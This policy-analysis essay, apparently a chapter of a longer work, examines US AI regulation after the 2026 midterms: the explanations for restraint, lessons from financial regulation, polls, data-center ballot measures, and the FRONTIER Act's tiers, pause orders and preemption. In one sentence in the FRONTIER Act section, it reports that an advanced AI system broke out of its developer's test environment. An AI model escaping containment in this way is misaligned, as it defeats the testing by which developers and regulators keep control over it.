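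## What each explanation predicts about the return of restraint

In June 2026 the administration held models back for a few weeks without any new law. Lasting restraint would probably need a new law, and the five explanations differ on what would lead Congress to pass one and how strict it would be.

| Explanation | Restraint returns when | Likely form | What would count against the explanation |
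|---|---|---|---|
| Industry lobbying | Voters pay close attention, or large companies want rules | Rules that large developers already meet, with stricter ones only while attention lasts | Strict rules pass over united industry opposition while few voters are watching |
| Election spending | Legislators stop expecting an attack to cost them their seats | Acts of Congress, with new sponsors from close districts | Members in close races stay as cautious as before, although the AI committees did badly |
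| Economic dependence | AI investment matters less to growth, or officials think a rule will not reduce it | Testing and disclosure, with few limits on building | A national limit on data centers during an investment boom |
| Competition with China | China accepts similar limits, or the American lead looks secure | Mutual limits, combined with tight chip export controls | A law that delays American models while unrestrained Chinese developers are catching up |
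| Beliefs and institutions | An event persuades officials, and someone has the authority or the votes to act | Executive action first, then legislation if enough members agree | Officials who believe in the danger and have the votes still do nothing |

### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually gets its way on subjects that voters ignore. He compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Few voters think about these rules, but managers care a great deal about them because they can lose their jobs in a takeover. Culpepper found that the rules tended to follow what organized managers wanted, whichever party was in government. He attributed this mainly to the managers' lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators and reporters, not to campaign donations.

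Politicians have little reason to master a subject that wins them no votes, so they leave it to people who seem to understand it. When the public becomes interested, politicians have a reason to hire staff, hold hearings and question what the industry tells them.

Suppose a legislator represents 400,000 voters, and 5% of those paying attention to an issue would change their vote because of it. If 1% are paying attention, the issue would change 200 votes. If 20% are, it would change 4,000. A legislator who thinks the industry's goodwill is worth 2,000 votes will side with the industry in the first case and with the voters in the second, even though the industry is equally rich in both.

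Business can still win when the public is paying attention to an issue, but it has to either persuade people or wait until they lose interest.

### What happened to financial regulation

American finance went through all of these stages. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who ran the agency that oversees futures trading, asked whether the government should regulate privately traded derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate). The Treasury and the Federal Reserve objected. In December 2000, when few voters knew what a derivative was, Congress exempted most of these contracts from regulation in a law it attached to a large spending bill.

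After millions of people lost their jobs or homes in the 2008 financial crisis, politicians could no longer leave bank regulation to specialists. In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act despite heavy lobbying. The act made much derivatives trading more transparent, created a consumer protection bureau, and required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets.

Banks won relief from some rules once public attention had moved on. In December 2014 Congress repealed most of a provision that would have made banks move certain derivatives out of their federally insured subsidiaries. The repeal was again part of a spending bill. The New York Times had reported the year before that Citigroup's recommendations made up more than 70 of the 85 lines in an earlier House version of the repeal. In 2018 members of both parties voted to raise the asset threshold for automatic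 strict supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion.

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had about $209 billion in assets, above the old threshold but below the new one. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that lighter standards and less assertive supervision had contributed to the failure.

Most of Dodd-Frank survived, however. Once it was law, its defenders benefited from the difficulty of changing existing policy, as banks had before the crisis. If AI follows the same course, supporters of restraint will have limited time to pass a law, and any later weakening will most likely come through its exceptions and thresholds.

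The comparison has a weakness. Congress took almost two years to pass Dodd-Frank, even after an undeniable disaster. The AI incidents of 2026 alarmed some senators but hurt few voters directly, so they may not hold the public's attention for that long.

### What voters said about AI in late 2026

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast," 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% said "too slow." About eight in ten considered it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, which is President Trump's main reason for refusing to slow down.

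Of two other polls, one found no majority and the other found a smaller one. In a September survey, half of the voters said AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). In October, more than half of voters said they opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

These answers show unease, but they do not show which policy people would support. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a licensing agency or might want companies to slow down voluntarily. It is also easy to oppose superintelligence when the question does not mention the drawbacks of stopping it.

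The best evidence that AI affected the midterms is an NBC exit poll in which, according to Gage, 56% of respondents called AI and data centers a major or crucial influence on their vote. AI had ranked only 29th out of 39 issues in an earlier Blue Rose survey. The two results may be compatible, because voters who are asked directly about a subject often call it important even if they would not have raised it themselves. The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, and a voter who liked both could have given the same answer as one who feared both. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

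Even so, AI is no longer a subject for quiet politics. Hendrix (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of the Midterm Elections on US Tech Policy*, observed that candidates now have to take a position on AI and data centers. This probably weakens the industry's usual advantage, since legislators avoid what they think voters might punish.

The local votes on data centers were much clearer. Communities in 10 states voted on 41 measures, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The industry lost 40 and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. A measure usually reaches the ballot only where opponents have already organized, so these places are not a random sample. But opponents would not normally win nearly all such votes without support well beyond their own members.

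Goldman Sachs told investors the next morning to expect short-term moratoria that could affect about 45% of the data-center capacity planned in the United States, Hashim reported. Democrats had also won the governorships of Georgia and Texas, where they could slow construction further. Goldman's figure measures capacity that might be delayed, not lost. If companies planned to add 20 gigawatts, a six-month moratorium would postpone 9 of them, and developers might build some of those sooner in other states.

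### Why opposition to data centers may not restrain models

Many opponents of data centers worry about their electricity bills, their water or the noise. A moratorium addresses those worries but does not require anyone to test a model. A developer can still train its next model in an existing data center, and a county cannot tell whether that model is dangerous.

Majorities for two policies can also consist largely of different people. If 60% of voters oppose new data centers and 60% support federal testing of models, as few as 20% might hold both opinions. A politician who wins votes by blocking construction may gain few additional votes by supporting testing.

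The industry could also settle the dispute over data centers without accepting any rules on its models. Companies could pay for their own power plants, compensate nearby residents or build in remote places. If that satisfied most opponents, AI would get less public attention, and developers could more easily resist such rules.

Representative Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who helped write the June 2026 draft on preemption, saw a broader mandate in the results. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), she cited the ballot measures and exit polls as proof that candidates who promised AI rules had won. But the measures were about buildings, and most Democrats won in the Democratic wave regardless of what they had promised.

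Local opposition can still help supporters of model rules. It brings together left-wing critics of corporate power and Trump voters who distrust technology companies, two groups that rarely agree. It also gives legislators who had never thought about AI a reason to learn about it. Some of them may later support testing, but they would have to argue for it separately.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

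The main bill the new Congress will inherit is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. It grew out of their June draft, which both industry groups and unions had opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Two more Democrats and two more Republicans joined them as sponsors. One of the Republicans, Erin Houchin of Indiana, pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that same week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

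The act has three tiers of duties, which are cumulative. The table follows the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Developer | Who belongs to the tier | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Over the past three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion developing AI | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; undergo a yearly outside audit |
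| Very large | Over the past three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion developing AI | Hire a federally licensed verifier, with access to unredacted records, to judge whether the company's precautions are adequate |

A developer meets the law's standard for "adequate" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $100 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the model could pass. Many people would consider a 1% chance of such a disaster unacceptable whatever the benefits.

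The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also let the Secretary of Commerce stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." This power would be a form of state restraint. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to reach a decision. The provisional order would expire after 45 days at most, and a final order could add 90 days. The Secretary could therefore hold a model back for up to 135 days before having to renew the order, whereas the controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days.

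A company that disobeyed would owe up to $10 million per violation per day. The hypothetical model that earned $12 billion a year more than its predecessor would bring in about an extra $33 million a day, so the fine for a single violation would not make defiance unprofitable. The threat of up to ten years in prison for willful violations would probably matter more to executives.

These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to state the basis for each order, bear the burden of justifying it at a hearing and publish final orders. The June letter to Anthropic met none of these conditions. But the clause might not have prevented that letter, because the Commerce Department could have said it was acting against foreign spies rather than a catastrophic risk.

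In return, states could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risks. The provision targets the laws in California and New York and an Illinois law requiring yearly audits. It covers fewer subjects than the June draft's three-year ban on state rules about AI development, but it has no end date. States would keep their powers over child safety, their own use of AI, and companies that use AI without developing it. A state ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one Governor Newsom vetoed, does not clearly fall under any of the three prohibited subjects, so courts might have to decide whether states could pass one.

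### Where the bill could weaken

Supporters and critics of the act disagree about how much Congress should leave to others. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, called the act the most promising proposal so far. He approved of it relying on licensed verifiers rather than detailed technical standards, which would soon be out of date. But Culpepper's argument suggests that if Congress leaves the details to an agency, companies will negotiate them after most voters have stopped watching.

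The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, including the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the conditions for licensing verifiers. A new official, the under secretary for AI security, would be in charge. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* mainly criticizes the bill for doing so little to set up this official's office. The bill introduces the under secretary among its definitions, and none of its nine sections is about funding the office. An understaffed regulator would have to rely on the companies' expertise, as officials did in finance.

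Developers would also hire the verifiers who judge them. Before 2008, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of those ratings proved far too high. To prevent this, the act requires verifiers to prove their independence from the industry and federal auditors to report on it every year. But a verifier that depended on a few large clients might still hesitate to fail one of them.

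Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the act would preempt state laws and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. Both objections are reasonable, especially the second, because the 2026 incidents showed how much outsiders depend on companies to disclose what happens during testing.

Congress has not voted on the act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* most recently listed it as still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so the act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

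Trahan is already planning a stronger version of the July bill. It would place evaluators inside the largest developers, require reports of near misses, and let the government order corrections or pause models when a developer fails to reduce catastrophic risk adequately. The last change could matter most, because officials could apparently act when a developer's precautions were poor. The July bill would require them to find that a catastrophe was imminent, which is difficult to prove about a model that nobody fully understands.

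### The votes for something stronger

On the day after the election, Hashim predicted that Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. He expected it to include strict safety standards, compulsory testing, government approval for the most powerful models and narrower preemption. If Congress has not passed such a bill by the end of April, he will have been wrong at least about the timing.

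Hashim thought the Democratic victory might leave the party with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. With 56 senators, Democrats would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. He thought the defeat would make Republicans more willing to oppose Trump, and that the AI committees' poor results would make members of both parties less afraid of them.

This arithmetic holds only if Democrats agree with one another, and so far they do not. In June, the three leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said that Trahan's draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment," according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). One of them, Ted Lieu, promised a separate framework by the end of the year. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to take half ownership of major AI companies and use its board votes to block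 harmful decisions. A bipartisan group also published its own plan after the election, in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Preemption may divide them most. Suppose all 56 Democrats but only three Republicans would support a testing law that left state laws alone. The bill would fail by one vote. If its sponsors added preemption to attract Republicans and lost eight Democrats, they would need 12 Republicans instead of four. Republican leaders also disagree. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, favored preemption but wanted the legislation to come from the Energy and Commerce Committee, not from Obernolte.

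Public ownership would divide the parties in a less familiar way. Trump said in June that he would discuss federal stakes in AI companies with their executives, so Sanders's idea has some support where testing rules have little. It is doubtful that public ownership would lead to restraint. The government's representatives could vote to delay a dangerous model, but a government that received half of the profits would have a new reason to release it. Economic dependence on AI companies would then extend to the federal budget.

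### The president's signature

Even a united Democratic Party would need Trump to sign a bill or let it become law by doing nothing for ten days while Congress is in session. Otherwise it would have to override his veto, which would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. On Hashim's figures, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and at least 29 Republican representatives.

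Hashim thought Trump might sign a bill that would have been unthinkable a year earlier, because Trump hates losing and might blame his advisers for the defeat. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's record on AI. But he will not face voters again, and in September he was still dismissing the danger.

Trump has another reason to refuse to sign the FRONTIER Act. In June 2026 his officials showed that they could take models off the market without a hearing or a published rule. The act would replace at least some of that freedom with deadlines, written findings and judicial review. A president who wanted to restrain developers but preferred to decide each case himself might veto a law that most supporters of restraint consider too weak.

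Congress could attach AI rules to a bill that Trump wants, such as the annual defense bill. Supporters of preemption and of export controls have both tried this, with mixed results. It would return the negotiations to party leaders and their staff, and a well-connected company may find it easier to get a clause removed in those talks than in a public debate.

### Softer opposition from companies

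Companies have become less hostile to regulation, and Hashim expects this to continue because they don't want to antagonize the new Congress or a possible Democratic president in 2029. A frontier developer's blueprint from June 2026, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analyzed, shows what companies might accept. It proposed writing the state laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law, strengthening the Commerce Department's testing center, and then preempting the states. Much of this would add little to the obligations of large developers, which already have to comply with California's law, and preemption would prevent states from passing stricter laws. The lobbying explanation predicts this kind of offer when an industry expects some law to pass. A company would give stronger evidence of a real change by supporting a power that officials could use against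 its own next model, as Anthropic said it would after its dispute with the government, and by continuing to support it while Congress wrote the details.

### A possible opening with China

Public warnings about advanced AI from Chinese officials could create an opening for mutual limits. Suppose a leading Communist Party journal warned that frontier models might escape human control. The warning would not commit China to anything, and China could benefit from encouraging Americans to slow down. But American officials would have some reason to think China might accept limits of its own. In the basic trust dilemma, they would slow down only if they put the chance of Chinese cooperation above 50%. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, the threshold is about 11%. An official whose estimate rose from 8% to 15% after reading the warning would therefore keep racing in the first case and slow down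 in the second. Inspections or limits on computing power that each side could verify would be much better evidence than warnings.

### Predictions for 2027

The explanations make different predictions about the coming year. All the deadlines in the table are in 2027.

| By | One prediction | A competing prediction |
|---|---|---|
| June 30 | Election spending: members from close districts lose their fear of the AI committees and sponsor rules on models almost as often as like-minded colleagues in safe seats | Beliefs: sponsorship depends on how dangerous members think AI is, so the gap between close and safe seats barely changes |
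| July 31 | Institutions: a bill that lets officials stop a release wins a Senate majority but fails to get 60 votes, or Trump vetoes it | Lobbying: the bill loses that power in committee, before any vote by the full Senate |
| October 31 | Economic dependence: more states give officials power over models than restrict data-center construction statewide | Salience: more states restrict construction, because voters notice data centers most |
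| December 31 | Competition with China: Congress passes no law that could delay an American model unless China accepts a comparable limit | Beliefs: Congress passes such a law after another serious incident, whatever China does |
| December 31 | Lobbying: if news coverage of AI falls, officials weaken the rules that carry out any new law | Beliefs: officials who are convinced of the danger keep the rules strict, even if few voters are watching |

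The October prediction may be the most useful, because it does not depend on Trump or the filibuster. Most state legislatures will have finished their regular sessions by then. Salience and economic dependence are both plausible reasons for a governor to act. Salience favors restricting data centers, because voters object to them, but restrictions would also threaten investment. Economic dependence favors requiring model tests, which would threaten much less construction, though fewer voters would notice. The comparison should count only statewide measures adopted in 2027, because local opponents of data centers have a large head start.

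The July prediction is harder to judge, because senators sometimes vote for a bill they dislike when they know it will fail. A majority vote would be stronger evidence that the 60-vote rule was the obstacle if it included senators who had negotiated the text or turned down a weaker version. If Democrats never bring a bill to a vote despite their majority, neither the filibuster nor the president can be the whole explanation.

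The two December predictions about beliefs depend on events that may not happen. Without another incident, researchers could learn little from Congress's inaction about whether officials would respond to one. And if no law passes by early summer, there may be no rules to weaken by the end of the year. If the FRONTIER Act were signed on March 31, its first rules would be due on September 27, leaving three months to compare what Congress had promised with what the Commerce Department wrote.
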